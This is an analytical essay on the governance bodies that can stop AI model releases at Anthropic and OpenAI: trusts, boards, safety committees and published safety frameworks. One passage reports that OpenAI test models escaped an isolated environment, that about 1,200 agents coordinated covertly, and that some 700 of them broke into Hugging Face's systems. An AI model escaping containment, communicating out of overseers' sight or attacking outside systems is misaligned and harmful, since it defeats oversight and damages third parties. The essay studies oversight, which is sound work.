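Accounts of stockholders' power over the Trust differ, largely because they describe documents from different dates. When Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, it let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) similarly wrote that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust, in a June report on a paper that compares Anthropic with OpenAI.

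The certificate that loops read in October had no clause letting other stockholders override the Trust. It did allow the Trust's special stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the consent of the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes. From this, loops inferred that any means of dismantling the Trust without its consent must be in the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The two accounts are compatible, because the certificate can protect the special stock while the trust agreement lets stockholders abolish or alter the body that holds it.

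The listing then changed the balance among stockholders. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the general vote, so outside investors can no longer assemble a supermajority of it without them. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. His account is the best guide to the present position because it is the only one of these that describes the listed company. It is consistent with the prospectus's cover page, where Anthropic says that the Trust "generally" has authority over its directors and that employees vote on certain limited matters.

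If Mowshowitz is right, the employees' support is decisive even without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has given its employees, who are its administrative staff in Weber's sense, a formal vote in a conflict between the founders and the Trust that is supposed to check them. Whether that protects the Trust depends on whom the employees would support. They have chosen to work for the founders, and many presumably own stock that would lose value if the company shelved an important model. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, its employees revolted in support of him. But employees who were frightened by a model they had built might not vote with a founder who wanted to release it.

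The founders would find it harder to change the charter by the ordinary route. Under Delaware's general rule, the board must approve an amendment, then holders of a majority of the votes must adopt it. The founders can block any amendment, and so can the Trust's directors if they hold a majority of the board and vote together. Still, the charter is not especially slow to change. Anthropic amended it in September 2026, and the founders' share required another amendment at the listing.

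### What the Trust can block

Under the October certificate, the Trust had a veto over the conversion of its own special stock. It may have others. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed.

The Trust's better documented right is to receive advance notice from Anthropic of certain actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. He presumes that the Trust could then act through its directors. Selling access to a model that stays on Anthropic's computers does not obviously count as transferring it, so an ordinary release may not require notice.

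Neither the company's stated purpose nor the powers of its five share classes assign the release decision to anyone. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority to run the company day to day or set its strategy. Executives and staff decide how to deploy a model, and the board supervises them.

The Trust therefore has to stop a release indirectly. It would first need to learn of the danger and persuade its directors to act. If they refused, it could remove them and elect others. The new majority could then order the chief executive to hold the model back, and dismiss him if he did not. A chief executive who knows the Trust has this power may behave more carefully, but each step takes time, and there is little time in the final days before a launch.

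### The case for the Trust, and against it

The Trust's designers wanted to fix a weakness of public benefit corporations. Investors usually elect the directors and can replace them, so the directors have a strong reason to use their legal freedom in the investors' favour. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains how trustees with no financial interest elect a gradually increasing number of directors, which makes those directors accountable for the company's public purpose as well as its profits.

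Kydland and Prescott's argument supports giving part of the board to people who would not share in the gain from a rushed release. Anthropic's leaders could commit themselves this way in 2023, while they still had little to lose by it.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the commitment might be empty. Stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Stein-Perlman wrote that a body meant to act against people with enormous financial incentives is difficult to design, and that its drafters could leave it without practical power even if they wanted it to work.

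Some of this criticism is now out of date. The Trust has appointed directors, and for a few weeks in 2026 its appointees were a majority of the board. Investors are also less likely to abolish the Trust, since the founders can outvote them. But the founders' share already protects the company from impatient investors. The Trust could add protection from the founders, and there the criticism still applies. Anthropic welcomed the appointments it has announced, so they don't show whether the Trust would choose a director the founders opposed. Daniela Amodei praised both Bernanke and Vas Narasimhan, whom the Trust chose in April.

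Secrecy makes the dispute hard to settle. Stein-Perlman obtained the certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware, as anyone can, but in early October 2026 neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement to which the Trust is apparently a party was public. loops notes that the voting agreement could conceivably oblige the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Until Anthropic publishes both agreements, outsiders have little reason to rely on the Trust as a commitment.

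### When the founders leave

The founders' majority ends when Class F disappears, which happens once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The public's Class A shares would then decide the general vote. The Trust would still elect most of the board, and its share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on.

This is a planned succession of the kind Weber described, in which authority moves from particular people to an office. The founders' combined majority lapses, so they cannot leave it to their children as a patrimonial ruler might. The trustees' position continues when individual trustees leave.

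Directors would also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, so only about a third would face election in any year. On a board of seven, an outsider who bought up Class A shares could contest two or three seats at the first annual meeting, some of which would belong to the Trust. Reuters notes that companies once favoured staggered boards as a defence against hostile takeovers, but that most large American companies have since moved to annual elections, which make directors more responsive to shareholders.

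Anthropic has also planned for someone else acquiring the Trust's share. Its directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, but these mainly require balancing, so they would do little to restrain a new owner who chose directors with a different idea of the right balance.

It is also unclear who could overrule the Trust once the founders' share is gone. If nobody could, that might please people worried about investors, but the public would be relying on the character of up to five trustees who elect their own successors.

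### OpenAI's charter and conversion

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and published a charter in April 2018. The charter is a statement of principles and has none of the legal provisions of a certificate of incorporation. OpenAI undertakes in it to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and defines such intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also says that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, and promises to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power.

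The most rule-like promise in OpenAI's charter is to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The suggested trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would judge the rival's values, attitude to safety and chances itself. The charter names nobody who could enforce the promise against OpenAI's leaders, and it does not specify who decides whether a model is released.

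For several years OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The foundation also kept a special right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors.

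On paper, this is a stronger power than the Trust's. The foundation chooses the whole board instead of four of seven directors, and the conversion gave no founder a majority of the votes. But when the conversion took effect, all but one of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. To dismiss the company's directors for approving an unsafe release, the foundation would have needed those same people to vote for their own removal.

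The settlement with the attorneys general addressed this only slightly. It required at least two of the foundation's directors to be off the company's board within a year, which gives the foundation some independent directors but no independent majority. It also required the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. That is stricter than the balancing duty of an ordinary public benefit corporation, though the directors still have to decide what the mission requires. The terms of the conversion also confirm that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release.

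The arrangement depends on the settlement staying as it is. A critic told Fortune in June 2026 that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it, should the structure hinder a stock market listing at a good price. "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants," he said. OpenAI would at least have to ask two public officials who do not work for it, whereas Anthropic's founders would need the support of their own employees.

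### The two companies under the six questions

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did the founding documents fix a release criterion in advance? | No, only a general purpose | No, only a general purpose |
| Who judges whether a release serves the purpose? | Management, under a board with four of seven seats elected by the Trust | Management, under a board appointed by the foundation; its safety committee can intervene |
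| Who can waive the purpose for one release? | Nobody needs to, because directors balance it against other interests each time | Nobody formally, but directors interpret what the mission requires |
| Who can amend the arrangement? | The board and the founders together; the founders with employees can overrule the Trust | OpenAI, but it needs the attorneys general to change what it agreed with them |
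| Who can enforce it against the chief executive? | The Trust, by replacing directors | The foundation, by replacing directors who are mostly its own |
| Who can read the reasons? | The public gets an annual report; the trust and voting agreements were unpublished in early October 2026 | The public can read the settlement's terms, but OpenAI's charter requires no published reasons for a release |

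The annual report in the Anthropic column is Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which ends with a commentary from the Trust. Regular commentaries could become useful evidence if the trustees ever used one to object to something the company did.

Neither company's purpose specifies a test result or capability that would keep a model off the market, so a trustee or foundation director who wanted to stop a release could not point to a clause that the chief executive had broken. They would have to argue that their judgement of humanity's interests was better than his, and he would probably know more about the model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, recalls that OpenAI's nonprofit board relied on its own judgement when it removed Altman in 2023, telling the public that he had not been "consistently candid". He was back within days, and most of the directors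 who had removed him left.

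## Boards and committees that can stop a release

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman and used it, but he returned as chief executive within days. A board or committee that is supposed to stop a release can fail in the same way, because it needs more than legal authority.

A board or committee also needs someone to tell it about a planned launch and the test results early enough for it to act, and that person usually works for the managers who want the launch. Its members need enough independence to refuse, which is hard for people who owe their seats or their income to the chief executive. They also need staff who will carry out the refusal, because a decision to hold a model back works only if the engineers who run the servers leave it switched off.

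### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled a commercial subsidiary in which Microsoft held 49 per cent. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that the directors chose their own successors and apparently owned little or no stake in the subsidiary. OpenAI had warned every investor that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

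The board had six members. Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company: the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and the management scientist Tasha McCauley. The four members other than Altman and Brockman made up a majority.

At noon on 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. Altman gave his account in 2026, at the jury trial of a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought against him and the company. He testified that he warned the directors that announcing the dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they answered that it was too late to stop it (Lopatto, 2026). The directors said publicly that they had dismissed him because he had not been consistently candid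 with the board, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned.

Microsoft had learned of the decision only moments before. It publicly reaffirmed its partnership with OpenAI but privately pressed for Altman's return, as did other investors led by Thrive Capital. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission".

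On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees in a memo that removing Altman was the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it with colleagues to lead a new research team. The next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

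On 22 November the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Every director except D'Angelo agreed to step down, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

The directors' motives are still in dispute. Fried and Reiter cite press reports that they thought Altman was commercialising products too hastily, and that he had clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. But according to Stokel-Walker, an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. The two explanations overlap, because directors who cannot believe what the chief executive tells them cannot judge whether his releases are safe. The board reportedly found out about the release of ChatGPT only afterwards.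 Still, nobody has shown that the directors dismissed Altman to stop the release of a particular model.

### Charisma or a badly used power

Weber's point that the staff together are stronger than the ruler applied to OpenAI's directors. Four of them remained after Altman and Brockman had gone, and even when Sutskever changed sides, the other three were a majority. They had the votes to keep refusing to reinstate Altman, but most of the staff would probably have left, leaving the board in charge of about 70 people.

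Charisma probably played some part in this defeat of legal authority. Altman no longer held an office to defer to, yet hundreds of employees announced that they would follow him to another company. But they also had ordinary reasons. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they risked little by threatening to leave, and those with a stake in OpenAI stood to lose money if it collapsed. Fried and Reiter cite a Harvard Law Review article that calls employees paid in shares "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about the company's social mission.

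Murati's testimony at the 2026 trial does not fit the charismatic reading well. In Weber's account, disciples believe in the leader's gifts. According to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, Murati said that Altman told different people different things and undermined her in her job. She supported his return because she thought the company might otherwise fall apart, and she seems to have been concerned about how many people would leave.

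The directors also used their power badly. They gave their largest investor almost no notice, and they told employees that Altman had misled the board without giving examples that anyone could check. Their first interim chief executive lasted two days and then signed the letter against them. If the directors had published their evidence and found a successor whom employees respected, they might have kept more of the staff. They might still have lost, because the employees' financial interests and Microsoft's offer would have been the same.

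The episode therefore supports Weber's point about staff better than his account of charisma. It is weaker evidence about vetoes on releases, because a committee that holds back one model asks much less of employees than a board that removes their chief executive. When a model is held back, employees keep their jobs, shares and leader, and only have to wait. But a veto is more credible when the people behind it can dismiss a chief executive who ignores it, and since 2023 any chief executive of OpenAI has had reason to doubt that the board could do so.

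### The Deployment Safety Board

At the time, OpenAI and Microsoft already had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky releases. Most of the public evidence about how the board worked comes from the 2026 trial and concerns two releases that are said to have bypassed it.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents while the stakes were low. If her account is right, the board's approval did not determine whether the model was released, because a partner that had the model could launch it alone.

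In the other case, according to AI Directory, Murati said in her deposition that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal team had decided a new model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board. McCauley gave similar testimony and named the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms. They were probably describing the same incident.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. When Molo put this to David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance, Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be harmless. Schizer was assuming that Molo would prove his facts, according to Piedmont Exedra, so his answer is not evidence that Altman skipped the review. The verdict did not settle the question either. The jury found for OpenAI because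 Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal.

The sworn testimony is good evidence that two senior colleagues believed Altman had misled people about the review. It is weaker evidence about what testing the model received, since staff can test a model extensively without a committee reviewing it. Both witnesses had also fallen out with Altman, and Murati now runs a competing company.

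Even if the lawyers had given that advice, which is the version most favourable to Altman, the Deployment Safety Board had a serious weakness because somebody else decided which models it would see. Weber's officials have a defined sphere of competence. When a board's sphere depends on the people it reviews, a model can be released without the board ever reviewing it. A rule that sent every new model to the board automatically would have left less room for a dispute about what the lawyers said.

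### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI made its present committee an independent body of the board in September 2024. The Decoder lists its members then as Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee and heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; D'Angelo, the only director who stayed on after the 2023 dispute; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. It still had four members in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Kolter said then that its work went well beyond "existential concerns". It could, for instance, halt a chatbot whose poor design might harm users' mental health.

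The committee's powers became part of an agreement with the state when OpenAI restructured. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, covers everything such a body needs.

| Need | Terms of the memorandum |
|---|---|
| Information | The chair may observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information that board regularly receives, plus anything further it receives on safety and security |
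| Independence | The chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one other foundation director must also serve only on the foundation's board |
| Authority | The company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security, and the committee can halt a release |
| Staff | The company must provide the people and resources that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides if the two disagree |

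The committee may stop a model even when "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". It can therefore decide that OpenAI's safety framework is too lax for a particular model, as well as check whether staff applied the framework correctly. Neither Altman, who makes the ordinary release decision under that framework, nor the company's board has a stated power to override the committee. In Schauer's terms this is discretion, much like the cadi's, but nothing in the memorandum lets the committee use it to approve a model that the thresholds forbid.

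It also matters whether the company must wait for the committee's approval or may release a model unless the members halt it in time. The memorandum mentions both powers, but the details are in a contract between the foundation and the company that OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has also not said publicly what counts as an action "relating to safety and security". Depending on the definition, the committee might review every model or only those that managers regard as dangerous. The narrower definition would bring back the Deployment Safety Board's problem.

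Some members are more independent of the company than others. Kolter serves only on the foundation's board, but when the conversion took effect, the other three also sat on the board of the company whose releases they were reviewing. The memorandum requires them to ignore stockholders' financial interests when reviewing releases. OpenAI met the deadline for a second foundation-only director when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

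### How the committee has used its power

When OpenAI restructured, the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett told KPBS (2025) that the committee was meant to play a "pretty active role" under the deal. The best public evidence of what the committee has done is Kolter's testimony in May 2026. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom that, according to Kolter, the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said its requests for more data before a final review had led to delays on many other occasions. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

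This is more than outsiders know about most such bodies, and Kolter said it under oath. But he did not publicly say which models were delayed, for how long, or why. The delays all came before OpenAI's decisions about its Astra models later in 2026. It is also unclear whether Altman wanted to release either model on the original date. If he did, and complied without arguing, the delays show that the committee can delay a release he wants. If he had no strong view, or the delay was only a few days, they show that the procedure works when little is at stake.

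The absence of resistance could mean that managers accept that the committee has the last word, or that the committee asks only for delays managers will tolerate, like the central banker in Lohmann's model who gives way before anyone overrides him. The word "requested" fits either explanation. Outsiders would learn more from a single documented case in which the committee insisted and Altman objected than from several further delays that everyone accepted.

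The committee's members are part-time directors. According to Kolter, about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but they are the company's employees, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation has its own staff to oversee the company. The foundation could demand such staff under the memorandum. Bret Taylor, who chairs both the foundation and the company's board, did not seem to think the foundation needed them. When asked at the trial whether it had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

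A board or committee's lack of staff matters most when something goes wrong inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some 1,200 of the company's AI agents had found a way to communicate with each other, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. The company realised that its models were behind the attack only a week later, after Hugging Face had made it public.

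None of this involved a release, but the committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their deployment. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. The chair's right to information would not have guaranteed that it had, because he is mainly entitled to what the company's board receives, and managers cannot pass on what they have not noticed. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation. Its four part-time members might do this rather badly if they depend on the teams whose decisions they are examining instead of hiring their own investigators.

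### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board also has a committee on safety and risk. According to KSL, its members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither man is an AI specialist, but Narasimhan has useful experience for this job because Novartis cannot sell a new drug until a regulator approves it.

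There is no public evidence that the committee can block a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement that Anthropic defer to its board on whether to release a dangerous model. The committee's two members could presumably take an objection to the full board, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. On paper, they have less power than OpenAI's committee, because Kolter and his colleagues do not need to persuade OpenAI's board.

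### Guardians who defeat their own mission

Fried and Reiter argue that these bodies may do too much, in addition to the usual worry that they will do too little because investors, founders and employees with shares will wear them down. Their concern is what they call self-appointed mission guardians, who answer only to themselves and can override investors for a social purpose. Investors cannot replace such guardians for losing money. Nor can a company reward them for serving the mission, since nobody can measure the benefit to humanity the way an accountant measures profit. Without either check, Fried and Reiter think, guardians may harm investors and set back their own cause.

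By one count, only three companies have had guardians whose purpose conflicted sharply with investors' interests from the start: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the firm's social mission and brand to an eleven-member board. Nine members were independent directors who chose their own successors, and Unilever appointed the other two. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

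The arrangement lasted two decades without open conflict. In July 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's decided not to renew the licence of its Israeli manufacturer, Avi Zinger, because he sold ice cream in the occupied territories. Unilever objected. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million in Unilever shares. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a very short period. Gioino (2026) puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

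In June 2022, before the licence was due to expire, Unilever settled a lawsuit by Zinger by giving him the rights he needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. The directors sued Unilever, which settled and promised, among other things, two payments of $2.5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business. The new parent company introduced a nine-year term limit that removed the chair and two other independent directors, and the rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. Only the parent's two appointees remained, though the former directors are challenging the changes in court.

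Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors dismissed Altman at least partly because they thought he was unsafe. As a result, he stayed, most of them left, and researchers with a reputation for caution, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually went on to found competitors.

The numbers are less damning than they look. Unilever published disappointing results around the time of the boycott, and the headline of the news article that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall in its shares attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. They say only that Altman's dismissal may have caused or hastened the departures of Sutskever and Murati from OpenAI. Murati had backed Altman's return, so her departure is weak evidence that the directors drove out their own allies. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes he writes about.

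A better reply is that the guardians failed because they had too little power over the people who did the work. Ben & Jerry's chief executive reported to Unilever. When the independent directors wrote a statement about leaving the territories, he added a promise to stay in Israel and published the statement against their wishes. Unilever could then give the Israeli business away without their consent. *Social Mission Impossible (2024)*, a law review article written before Fried and Reiter's, concludes from the company's history that the mission needs more legal protection from an unchecked parent, which is nearly the opposite lesson. OpenAI's directors had all the legal rights that Ben & Jerry's directors lacked, but their employees would not obey them either.

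The quieter years at Ben & Jerry's support this reply. The independent directors say that Unilever's chief executive for the brand proposed closing a Vermont factory in 2008, and that Unilever kept it open after they objected that the closure would devastate the local economy. Keeping the factory open, like delaying a release, was a limited demand that the parent company could accept. Guardians who regularly use narrow powers may do better than those who save their authority for a confrontation, and Kolter's two delays are at least consistent with that.

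Fried and Reiter could answer that insulation makes guardians careless about whether they can win. Directors who had to face Unilever's shareholders would probably have asked first how Unilever might respond, and OpenAI's directors might have sounded out Microsoft. This part of their argument still holds, and it applies to a safety committee that starts a dispute with a weak case. Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's current guardians will repeat the events of 2023 soon, partly because the directors know that engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere.

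That possibility also limits what a successful veto achieves. If one company holds back a dangerous model and a competitor without guardians releases something similar a month later, the veto has delayed the danger by only a month. Fried and Reiter expect few companies to install such guardians voluntarily. What happened after OpenAI's crisis seems to support them. Gioino reports that Sutskever and Murati, who both lived through it, did not adopt the structure when they set up their own AI companies.

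## Release criteria set in advance, and who can change them

A committee can argue more easily for holding back a model if it can name a requirement the model fails. Safety frameworks are supposed to provide such requirements, so that nobody has to work them out in the week of a launch, when everyone knows the downsides of a delay.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework. In September 2026, OpenAI was still applying the thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), although it had announced a revision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The companies wrote these documents for themselves, but laws in California and the European Union now refer to them.

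### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It looks for risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented danger, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development too.

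Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. One covers known chemical and biological weapons, and a second covers novel ones. A third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, and the fourth covers AI that can automate the work of large research teams. The company's experts assess its models against these thresholds and draft a Risk Report, which also explains whether the models' benefits justify the risks.

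Google DeepMind names capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without additional safeguards. It tests whether its models have reached these levels throughout their life and prepares plans to reduce the risk.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability named | High and Critical levels in three categories | Four thresholds | Capability levels linked to severe risks |
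| Test run | Company staff | Company experts, with outside testers as appropriate | Company staff, with outside parties where required or appropriate |
| Threshold judged | Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders | Experts, then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal judgement |
| Safeguards required | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Protections that the company plans to maintain or improve | A plan to reduce the risk |
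| Recommendation made | Safety Advisory Group | Experts, in the Risk Report | Staff, in the plan |
| Decision taken | Chief executive or someone he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal corporate bodies |

It is hard to identify who is responsible for the last steps at Google DeepMind. The February 2025 version of its framework gave examples of internal councils that might approve a plan, but didn't commit the company to using any of them. Version 3.1 added a section on governance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls that section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

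The first steps also depend on who is available to do them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. A reorganisation does not necessarily reduce testing, but a framework cannot trigger any action until someone has measured the capability it names.

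### How precise the thresholds are

Most thresholds are defined in qualitative terms. OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons applies to systems that "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. Two honest experts could read the same test results and disagree about whether the help was meaningful or significant.

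The companies have been more careful about what they compare a model with. OpenAI measures a model's assistance against the tools available in 2021. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of a few hundred leading specialists, in a world that otherwise had only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, each new model would seem to add little to the ones already on the market, and capabilities could build up over a series of releases without any model crossing the threshold.

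Anthropic uses numbers to define its threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible and substantial cause. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, increasing effective scale by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the speed, two such years of progress would fit into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough.

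Even this leaves a good deal to judgement, because someone must estimate how fast progress would have been without AI and how much of the change is due to it. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold to settle one such question. Suppose progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. AI has made research much faster than it would have been, but the model does not cross the revised threshold because the overall pace has not increased. This is reasonable, since Anthropic means the threshold to detect runaway acceleration. But the people who would have to act if a model crossed the threshold also helped decide what counts as crossing it.

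In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of the research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement has two indicators. One is that a new generation of models arrives in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. This is fairly precise, but by the time anyone could confirm it, the company would have been using the dangerous system for months. The other indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", would give earlier warning but is much vaguer.

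### When safeguards are good enough

A model that crosses a threshold may still be released if its safeguards are adequate, and the companies have kept even more room for judgement about what counts as adequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, objects that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The framework's phrase "sufficiently minimize" lets OpenAI decide how much risk may remain. OpenAI could have promised, for example, that outside testers would fail to get round the safeguards within a certain number of hours.

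OpenAI's instruction for Critical models sounds much stricter. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. This is about as close as any of these documents comes to a rule in Schauer's sense. But OpenAI also writes the standard for ending the halt and judges whether its safeguards meet it. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced both that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and that it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release.

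Anthropic used to define AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls. It still maintains the third level's controls for current models, including separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and measures to prevent theft of the weights. For future models, it now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue. For example, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the model will not make users or thieves significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

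There is a case for this. Anthropic found its lists too rigid, and a company could satisfy every item on an outdated list while missing a new method of attack. A developer making an argument has to address the actual model. But someone must decide whether the argument is strong, and Anthropic warns that developers may differ widely on what good risk assessment looks like. It thinks third parties with authority over every leading developer should eventually judge these arguments, but for now developers usually judge their own.

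### Who has the final say

At OpenAI the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group first makes recommendations, which the company's leadership "can approve or reject". The group consists of OpenAI leaders, most of whom presumably work under Altman. It resembles the council of specialists whose advice Frederick William I could accept or reject, except that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule Altman.

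The framework still makes it harder for the chief executive to ignore a danger. If he rejects the advisory group's recommendation for stronger safeguards, the committee can ask him why, and he cannot truthfully say later that nobody had told him.

Anthropic gives the "ultimate determination" to two people, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approves the relevant development and release decisions, proposes changes to the policy and is responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two. If Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wanted to release a model and the officer refused, the officer's duty to approve releases suggests that the model would not be released, but Amodei runs the company that employs the officer.

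In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of the seven co-founders. A co-founder is harder to dismiss than an ordinary employee and has a part in the founders' vote, so he can object at less risk to himself. But Kaplan also has a stake in the company similar to Amodei's and has worked with him for years, so the two are likely to make some of the same mistakes. As the earlier calculation with two approvers showed, shared mistakes greatly reduce what a second signature adds.

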